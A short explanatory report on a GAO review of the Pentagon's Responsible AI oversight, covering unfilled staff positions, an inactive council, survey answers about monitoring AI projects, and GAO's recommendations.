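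The Responsible AI office had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). A council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

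GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI project. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for Responsible AI.

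These answers are worrying, but they do not show that anyone broke a rule. The instruction that now requires continuous monitoring of AI came into force a year after the survey. GAO cautioned that 10 cases cannot represent the whole department. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. A project may also have been tested carefully even if its requirements never mentioned the principles.

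Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, notes that the projects in the survey included target recognition and a system for countering camouflage. Directive 3000.09 already required AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's AI principles. It also required a plan for monitoring changes that might call for more tests. An office that cannot say whether anyone will monitor its system would have trouble showing that it meets the monitoring requirement.

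GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed, but officials told GAO that the Responsible AI division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while it was being restructured.
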